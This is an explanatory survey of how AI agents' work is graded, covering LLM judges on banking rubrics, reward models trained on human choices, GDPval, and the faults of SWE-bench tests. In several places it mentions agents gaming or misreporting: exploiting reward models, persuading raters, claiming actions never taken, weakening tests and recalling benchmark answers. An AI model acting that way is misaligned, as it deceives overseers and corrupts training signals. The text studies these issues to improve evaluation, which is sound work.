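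The choice of judge matters when grading spreadsheets. Lau and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced promising-looking financial models in which most key values were typed in as fixed numbers instead of calculated by formulas. Bankers consider this unacceptable because the financial model no longer updates when someone changes an assumption. Converting a spreadsheet to plain text can replace each formula with its current value, which hides this flaw from a judge that sees only the text, but an agentic judge can read the formula in the cell.

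A snapshot is enough for simpler work. Vidgen and colleagues checked 747 verdicts from Archipelago's judge against expert labels and found 98.5% correct. At that rate, the judge would get every verdict right on a four-criterion rubric about 94% of the time. But this is a favourable test, because 422 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks require a written message rather than a file, and the criteria mostly concern definite facts.

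### How often judges misapply a banking rubric

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues created a harder test, BankerVerifierBench, from the 24 banking attempts described earlier. Two practising bankers independently marked each of its 2,464 criteria as met or unmet, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some agreement would happen by chance, since 66.3% of the criteria are met. Two people who each marked that share as met at random would agree on 0.663² + 0.337², or about 55.3%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far the actual agreement goes from chance towards perfection:

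κ = (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.82

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Even experts working from detailed criteria disagreed on about one verdict in 13.

The same imbalance makes accuracy a misleading measure of a judge, because a judge that marked every criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. Dücker and colleagues therefore report F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines precision (the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of truly unmet criteria that it catches).

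F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that marks every criterion as met catches none of the unmet ones, so its recall and F1 are both zero, while one that marks them all as unmet gets an F1 of 0.504. Running on the model Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf caught about 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and wrongly marked about 111 of the 1,633 met ones as unmet. Its precision and recall were both close to 0.86, and its F1 was 0.864.

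Dücker and colleagues had a language model describe what a judge must do to assess each criterion, then grouped the descriptions into nine kinds of check to see where judges go wrong. The table gives the error rates when all four graders ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Agent-as-a-Judge, an older system originally for grading code, inspects files in a fixed series of steps.

| What the judge must do | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
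|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Inspect fonts, colours and layout | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| Compare a value with its source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Check labels and titles | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
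| Check disclosures and written claims | 5.2% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Check accounting conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| **All criteria** | 100% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| **Cost of grading all 24 attempts** | | $9.81 | $46.73 | $80.92 | $53.25 |

The top three graders differ more in cost than in accuracy. Archipelago cost almost five times as much as Gandalf, though its F1 of 0.852 was not statistically distinguishable from Gandalf's. AutoRubric was expensive because it sent the whole trajectory again for every criterion. The researchers stopped a run with the larger model GPT-5.4 after a single task cost $189. Gandalf judges about half a rubric in one session, so it can reuse what it has already opened.

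All four graders had trouble with visual layout and with tracing a value from one file to another. Gandalf had access to the original files, but AutoRubric and Archipelago were still slightly better at tracing values.

The underlying model also affects whether a judge errs toward accepting or rejecting. With GPT-6.1-Sol in place of Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf's F1 was about the same, at 0.849, but the judge wrongly accepted only about 22 unmet criteria instead of 115, and wrongly rejected about 266 met ones instead of 111. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it weights both errors equally. The stricter judge may be safer for training, because wrongly accepting a criterion does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

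Errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out in a long rubric. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash made about nine errors per attempt on rubrics of about 103 criteria, split almost evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If the errors were independent and the weights equal, the reward would typically be off by about 0.03. That is small compared with the difference between a good attempt and a bad one, but it could change which attempts GRPO reinforces in a group whose scores are nearly equal.

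Dücker and colleagues also tested the graders on 24 personal-productivity tasks, such as managing a calendar and messaging contacts, with 396 criteria in total. Gandalf had an F1 of 0.955, AutoRubric 0.934 and Archipelago 0.842. Archipelago's error rate was 21.8%, about twice its rate on the banking files. Many of the criteria depend on whether the agent sent a message or created an event, and a snapshot of files may contain little evidence of that. AutoRubric could find such evidence in the trajectory. Grading the whole set cost $1.43 with AutoRubric and $7.68 with Gandalf. The dataset is not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the comparison.

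Gandalf's results warrant caution because Handshake AI built the judge as well as BankerToolBench and BankerVerifierBench. RewardKit, an agentic judge that another team developed independently, also puts an agent in the environment and lets it choose what to inspect. On the banking criteria with GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit had an F1 of 0.884 against Gandalf's 0.883 and cost about a quarter less. This suggests that the general design works and that Gandalf's details matter less. Giving Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions or access to the agent's data services did not measurably improve its F1. Many criteria already state the expected value, and the agent's own files often contain the data that the judge would otherwise look up.

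### Criteria about what the agent did

Most of the banking criteria are *outcome criteria*, which concern what the agent produced, rather than *process criteria*, which concern how it worked. In the refund task, "the agent looked up the order before issuing the refund" is a process criterion, and the final state may not show that the lookup happened.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* introduced a judge called SAURON in October 2026. SAURON searches the trajectory and the final state with short queries, so it doesn't have to read everything. When it finds something relevant, it records a claim and the exact location of the supporting evidence. A separate step retrieves that evidence and tests the claim against it. This step compares stored values directly and makes another call to a language model for claims that need interpretation. SAURON can give a verdict only if claims that passed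 this test support it. If it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict, it marks the criterion as unmet.

In one example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. One criterion requires the report's Amazon total to match the account data. SAURON marks this criterion as unmet because the saved report lists $1,147, while the data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. Another criterion requires the agent to have checked a particular bank account before reporting the total, which SAURON confirms from the order of events in the trajectory.

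The researchers, most of them at Scale AI, tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant attempts with 2,586 criteria, 411 of them about process. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. Two people labelled each criterion and agreed on 95% before a senior annotator settled the rest. These are the F1 scores with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model:

| Judge | Evidence it can use | All | Process | Outcome | Cost |
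|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | final state | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | before-and-after snapshot | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| AutoRubric | request and final response | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | final state and trajectory | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |

Marking every criterion as unmet would give an F1 of about 0.46, so Agent-as-a-Judge was barely useful here, even though it had the same evidence as SAURON. SAURON beat Gandalf by 0.07 on process criteria and 0.03 on outcome criteria. Averaged over eight underlying models, its leads were 0.07 and 0.01.

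AutoRubric's much lower score here isn't directly comparable with its score in Dücker and colleagues' tests. They gave it the full trajectory, whereas *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* gave it only the user's request and the agent's final response. The 0.65 therefore measures how well a model can grade from the agent's own account of its work. Gandalf could read the trajectory in the banking tests but not in this comparison, which probably explains part of its gap on process criteria. In each paper, the authors had built the grader that scored best.

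### Planted faults

The SAURON researchers also altered recorded attempts to create faults with known answers. They made 637 pairs, 49 for each of 13 kinds of fault, and each pair had a faulty version and a clean one. In some faulty versions the agent claims to have done something it never did. In others, a tool reports that it saved a value, but the value is missing from the final state. The table gives the share of faulty versions that each judge assessed correctly and the share of clean versions that it got wrong:

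| Judge | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |
| AutoRubric, given the trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf, given the trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| AutoRubric | 51% | 68% |

Many of the faults are visible only in the trajectory, so the bottom three judges, which did not receive it, had little chance of catching them. The versions of Gandalf and AutoRubric that did receive it are a fairer comparison, but they still did much worse than SAURON. They were weakest when the trajectory and the final state disagreed. When a tool wrongly reported a value as saved, both flagged clean versions more often than they caught faults, although Gandalf could have checked the final state. SAURON and Archipelago made no errors on these pairs.

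The researchers designed the faults in this test, and all the original attempts came from one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also did not train an agent against SAURON, and an agent in training might find ways to mislead it that the test did not include.

Access to the trajectory contributed much more to SAURON's F1 score than the step that tests each claim, for which the paper is named. In tests on a mixture of ordinary criteria and planted faults, removing access to the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the claim-testing step lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

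SAURON's labels still differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In all but three of these cases, the difference was over how to interpret the criterion rather than what the agent had done. In 48 cases, SAURON applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next Amazon Prime billing date as May 22, 2026. The report said "next billing May 22", which the annotators accepted but SAURON rejected because the year was missing.

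## How does a human choice between two attempts become a training signal?

Someone writing a rubric has to predict what will matter in a task. People can choose the better of two finished attempts without doing that or explaining their choice. But a training algorithm needs a number for every attempt, so developers usually train a reward model on a limited number of these choices and use its scores.

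### Early experiments with robots and a browsing agent

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train agents that played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. While the agent learned from the reward model's scores, the software sent pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour to a person, and the reward model kept learning from the person's choices. The person could pick either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them.

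The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts. Using clips let Christiano and colleagues collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time.

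*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a language model that searched the web, quoted passages and wrote an answer with references. Comparing two answers to the same question took a person about ten minutes, more than 100 times as long as comparing two robot clips. The labellers checked only whether each claim was common knowledge or had a reliable reference, and did not research the facts themselves. They made about 21,500 comparisons. Pairs of labellers agreed 73% of the time, with half an agreement counted when only one of them called a tie. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the reward model may have learned those five people's tastes.

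In tests, people preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The method used in these two experiments to turn choices into scores is still standard, although agents have changed a great deal since then.

### From choices to scores

Both experiments used the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each attempt has a score, r, and that the chance of a person preferring attempt A to attempt B depends only on the difference between their scores:

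P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two attempts have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring attempt's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

Nobody observes these scores directly, so the reward model (usually a language model altered to output a single number) has to learn them from the choices. It learns from each comparison in four steps.

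1. The reward model scores both attempts.
2. The formula turns the difference into a predicted probability for the choice that the person made.
3. The software computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The loss is small if the model expected the choice and large if the choice was a surprise.
4. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which widens the gap in favour of the chosen attempt. The size of the push is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so surprising choices change the model most.

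A tie counts as half a vote for each attempt. Christiano and colleagues also assumed people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so a few careless answers cannot distort the scores much. Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 of their comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for testing. They found doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%.

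The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no particular meaning, and no score separates success from failure.

### The refund task, with and without the database

Suppose ten people read the emails from the two refund attempts and see nothing else. Seven choose B's warm, detailed email over A's curt one. The scores fit these choices best when the predicted probability of choosing B is 0.7, which gives

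r_B − r_A = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

If these were the only two attempts in the group, GRPO would reinforce B, including the cancellation, as it would under the weighted rubric. The readers judged the emails reasonably, but they could not see the cancellation. They also could not tell that A's explanation was false, because they did not have the customer's original complaint.

Now suppose the same ten people also see the complaint and a list of the database changes. They weigh a false explanation against a cancelled order, and only two still choose B. The difference becomes ln(2/8), or about −1.39, so A now has the higher score and training reinforces A.

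The reward model needs the same evidence as the people choosing between the attempts. If they see the database changes but the model receives only the emails, it can only use the text to predict their choices. From this pair, it would learn that people prefer curt emails.

### Four uses of human choices

Developers use people's reactions to an agent's work in four ways, and only some of them produce a reward.

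A reward model trained on a fixed number of human choices can grade any number of new attempts. But its scores become less reliable as the agent changes during training and starts to produce attempts unlike the ones people compared. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new choices throughout training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

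**Selecting attempts to imitate** requires no reward. The agent attempts a task several times, people or a reward model pick the best attempt, and the developer trains the agent to reproduce it as if it were a human demonstration. The agent copies the whole attempt, including the cancellation if people pick B. WebGPT's best version used a similar selection step without further training. It wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest.

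**Learning from users of a live product** replaces hired raters with customers. A user of a coding agent might keep its edit, undo it or ask again, and the developer can turn each reaction into a reward, for example 1 for keeping the edit and 0 for undoing it. The tasks are real and the feedback costs little to collect. However, each user normally sees only one attempt, so they can't compare it with another, and the agent can't repeat the same customer's lamp refund eight times to form a GRPO group. Users also react only to what they notice. The customer in the refund task might thank the agent for attempt B's email and discover two weeks later that the other order never came, by which time training may already have rewarded the cancellation.

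**Ranking finished models** usually means converting many pairwise results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 0.85 gap between the refund attempts would be about 147 Elo points. But a model's rating summarises its results on many tasks, so it can't be used to choose which of eight attempts at one task to reinforce. Dücker and colleagues likewise distinguish pairwise grading, which suits leaderboards, from grades for single attempts, which can serve as rewards. A developer could still train a reward model on the comparisons behind a ranking. *Ranking Unraveled*, a study of ranking algorithms, also notes that Elo can produce inconsistent results.

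### GDPval and how often experts agree

WebGPT's labellers compared answers a few paragraphs long, while experts for OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work that takes a professional seven hours on average. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and mechanical engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. The work to be compared consists of files such as spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs.

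For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared models' work with a human professional's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled results, then ranked the results and explained their ranking in writing. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

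The experts did not know which model had produced which file, but they could sometimes have guessed. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each judgement a value H, which is 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is then

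agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two experts who pick opposite winners score 0, and a preference against a tie scores 0.5. On this measure, experts agreed 70.8% of the time. Coin flips would give 50%, so the experts were less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If every pair had a right answer and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. But some of the disagreement is probably about what good work looks like, and more experts would not resolve that.

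By contrast, the two bankers who marked rubric criteria for Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of them. The tasks and measures differ, but unsurprisingly, experts agree more on whether a figure is correct than on which of two reports is better. Agreement also depends on how close the two attempts are in quality. In GDPval, it was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human's.

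OpenAI also trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that it receives a rubric along with the request and the files. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The grader is based on GPT-5, and models often favour their own output. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as its lack of internet access. OpenAI still recommends having human experts do the grading.

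In the original *GDPval* results, experts rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* reports about 74% for the top model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reuses the tasks to rank models by blind pairwise comparison, and gives the agents web browsing and a command line. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and measures the others against it.

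Other researchers use models instead of people as judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models comparing GDPval work agreed with one another 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. This measures the models' consistency with one another, not their agreement with experts, and the models may share the same biases.

### Why choices are a weak signal for agents

A choice between two robot clips covers only a second or two of movement, which makes it fairly easy to train the reward model to link the choice to particular actions. A choice between two of the banking attempts described earlier covers dozens of tool calls and several files. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the early work, warns that feedback on trajectories can be very sparse. Cutting office work into clips would not help much, because nobody can tell whether opening a particular spreadsheet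 was a good step without knowing what the agent did next.

People also miss changes that nobody shows them, as with the cancelled order, and an agent that gets better grades when they miss something may learn to persuade them instead of doing the task. GDPval largely avoids hidden changes because its results are files that an expert can open. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks as well-defined and relatively self-contained. An agent that sends messages or edits a company's records leaves results in many more places, and an expert would have to check all of them to compare two attempts fairly.

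Even when people see everything, their choice doesn't record why they made it. The seven readers who chose B's email may have liked its apology, its explanation or its length. A reward model can separate these only if it is trained on many pairs in which they vary independently. If apologetic emails in the data are usually also long, it may learn to reward length. Nakano and colleagues had labellers rate the references and often mark which claims the references supported, but trained the reward model on the final choice alone, treating "much better" the same as "better". When they tried to use the other ratings as well, the reward model's accuracy did not improve significantly.

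The lack of a pass mark matters most when every attempt is bad. If two attempts both cancel the second order, people still choose the one with the better email, and their choice doesn't record that both failed. Likewise, bankers could have picked the better of any two BankerToolBench outputs they had judged unready for clients.

Comparing the agent's work with a professional's partly solves this, because "at least as good as the expert's" is a kind of pass mark. GDPval uses this comparison, as did one of WebGPT's tests. But a professional has to do every task first, and the standard is only as high as the quality of that person's work.

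### What people notice without a written rule

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts often consider structure, style, appearance and relevance as well as correctness. A rubric can include these qualities, but its author has to describe them precisely enough for a judge to apply. Even the bankers who wrote BankerToolBench's rubrics found this hard at first. Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, agents trained on people's choices outperformed agents trained on the task's actual reward, which was written in code. This may be because people also gave credit for progress towards the goal.

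People can also penalise a fault that no one predicted. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Someone writing a rubric before seeing the files would have had little reason to ban black squares, but an expert comparing two reports sees them immediately. According to the experts' written reasons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues then told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often.

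It took the experts' written reasons to identify what to fix, because their choices showed only that something was wrong. In another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis grades work that has both factual and less definable qualities. It uses a rubric for instructions, evidence and conclusions, and pairwise comparisons for the quality of the analysis and the presentation.

### Written feedback in place of a bare choice

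Experts who have already spent an hour studying an attempt can write down what they think of it with relatively little extra work. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much a grader can learn from such comments. They used two kinds of writing that code cannot check, short stories by Qwen3-8B and plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 for experiments in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

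The experts in this study were also language models. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans, standing in for human specialists who are too expensive to consult often. For each text, the expert wrote a detailed assessment and gave a score. A weaker model, the same one that was learning to write, served as the everyday grader. The procedure repeats three steps:

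1. Train the writer for a while on the everyday grader's scores.
2. Ask the expert to assess some of the writer's new texts.
3. Use those assessments to improve the everyday grader, then resume training.

Ye and Benton first measured how much the writer improved when the expert scored every text, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. The expert's ratings rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of that improvement the cheaper methods achieved and how many fewer expert assessments they used:

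| How the everyday grader learns | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| It receives no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on the feedback goes into its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on the feedback changes the grader itself | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped with the stories but did no better than the unaided grader on the plans. Further training on the feedback worked much better in both cases.

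The expert's comments mattered more than the scores. Ye and Benton trained one grader on the scores alone, using as much data as their largest story run. Within 200 training steps of each update, the writer's scores from this grader were rising while the expert's ratings fell. A grader that learned from only the comments achieved about 80% of the full improvement, the same as one that received both.

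These savings are relative to having an expert score every text. Ye and Benton did not test pairwise choices, so their study does not measure how many choices a written comment is worth. They ran each method only once or twice, on single pieces of writing with no tools or database, and human experts may be less consistent than a model. Human experts would also still need a lot of time. The smallest of the runs that trained the story grader on comments began with about 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. If each assessment took an hour, roughly the time a GDPval comparison takes, the first batch alone would take about 3,000 hours.

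## In software work, what do tests miss that rubrics or human reviewers catch?

The evidence so far covers each grading method in a different kind of work: state checks for databases, rubrics for banking files, and human choices for reports and slide decks. Software allows a more direct comparison because developers can test a code change by running it, mark the same change against a rubric, and ask an experienced colleague whether to accept it.

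### How tests grade a code change

Many coding tasks for agents come from open-source projects, which keep their code and its history in a public *repository*. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in an *issue*, and a developer responds with a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The project's *maintainers* review the patch and merge it into the main version if they approve it.

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of resolved issues from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the grading works.

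1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the human fix. It does not see the tests.
2. It edits the code and submits a patch.
3. The grader runs the *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue.
4. The grader runs the *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed both before and after the human fix. A failure here means that the agent's patch has broken something.
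5. The patch passes only if every test in both sets passes.

Suppose an online shop's refund function crashes whenever a customer has two orders. A fail-to-pass test would refund one of the two orders and check the amount. A pass-to-pass test would check that refunding a customer's only order still works. Both tests run the code instead of comparing it with the human fix, so they can accept a correct solution that looks different. But if no test checks the other order afterwards, a patch that issues the right refund and also cancels that order will pass.

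SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests usually come from the developer who wrote the original fix, and some accept only that fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a small study of 18 real issues from two large repositories. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. The table shows how many had each kind of problem:

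| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent wrote too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the problem in the first row, the patches that passed the tests had roughly the same problems as those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. This evidence is limited because only four patches passed, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

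METR (2026) addressed the first two weaknesses in a larger study. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR told them to overlook missing tests.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Human review is therefore a noisy grader too. To adjust for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

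Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because they found that the patches broke other code or did not fix the issue, problems the tests should have caught. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers also had to review without the automated checks they would normally run. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work.

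### Tests that are too narrow and tests that are too loose

METR's studies mainly concern tests that accept bad work, while OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, concerns tests that reject good work. The audit covered the 138 of 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

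In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the human fix that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

Another 26 tasks had what OpenAI calls *wide* tests, which check for behaviour that the task description never requested. In one case, the human patch fixed three bugs in a mathematics library and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Wide tests also reject good work. OpenAI later renamed this category "underspecified prompts".

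The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but that sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate. OpenAI's selection also makes the audit a poor way to find loose tests, because agents tend to pass the problems that have them.

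OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a human-written patch or the exact wording of a problem for some tasks. Such recall makes narrow tests less reliable, because a model can pass by remembering the detail they require. The tests for one task in Django, a framework for building websites, require a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's later history.

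OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This audit did look for loose tests. They were the fault that human reviewers chose most often in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human check put the figure at 4.1%.

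*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of tests that were too loose to catch a faulty patch. A user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure that had a small chart set inside a larger one. The agent's patch avoided the crash by reporting the small chart's size as zero. All the tests passed, but the small chart was no longer positioned correctly in the saved image.

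### Tests and a trained model as rival graders

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two graders on the same patches. Its agent made 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and each grader tried to pick the best one without seeing the benchmark's tests. The chosen patch counted as correct if it passed those tests.

The test-based grader ran the project's existing tests to remove patches that broke something, then ranked the rest by how many new tests they passed. A second agent had written the new tests after exploring the repository. The model-based grader ran no code. Using examples of correct and incorrect attempts, Jain and colleagues had trained a language model to answer YES or NO when asked whether an attempt was correct. They used the relative probability of YES as the score.

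| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Model-based grader | 42.8% |
| Test-based grader | 43.7% |
| Both together | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice among the 26 | 64.4% |

The two graders were about equally good but made different kinds of mistakes. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, which left many patches tied. A few tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

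The model-based grader could break ties, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that was given only the final patch, the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one incorrect attempt, the grader judged the patch correct, giving most weight to the agent's claims that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

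Jain and colleagues combined the tests with the model-based grader by keeping only the patches that the grader ranked highest, then adding its score to the number of tests passed. The score is between 0 and 1, so it mostly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Without the initial filtering, the combination solved 49.8%, probably because the misleading tests then raised the ranking of more bad patches. When the combination used only the project's existing tests, it solved 47.4%, so the newly written tests contributed almost half of the gain over the model-based grader alone.

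### Rubrics written after reading the code

Unlike a model that answers only YES or NO, a rubric can show the reasons for a grade. Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the repository and write a rubric for each issue. The criteria check whether the edits stay within what the fix needs, whether they do what the issue asks, whether they avoid cheating such as weakening existing tests, and whether the code should run properly. GPT-5 then applied the rubric by reading the patch, without running it. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

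Two models each made 16 attempts at all 500 problems. The table shows the share solved when different graders chose the patch, again according to the benchmark's hidden tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| New tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
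| GPT-5's direct rating of the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by an agent | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric did best with both models, and writing and applying it cost $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for writing and running new tests. When Claude wrote the rubric from the issue alone, without reading the repository, the results fell by 4.0 points for the first model and 1.4 for the second. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that combining the rubric with the new tests led to better choices than using either alone.

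These results do not show that rubrics are better than good tests. The rubrics outperformed tests written by an AI agent, and human-written tests were used to decide which grades were correct. A grader therefore would not score higher for catching problems that the human-written tests miss, for example by rejecting the Matplotlib patch.

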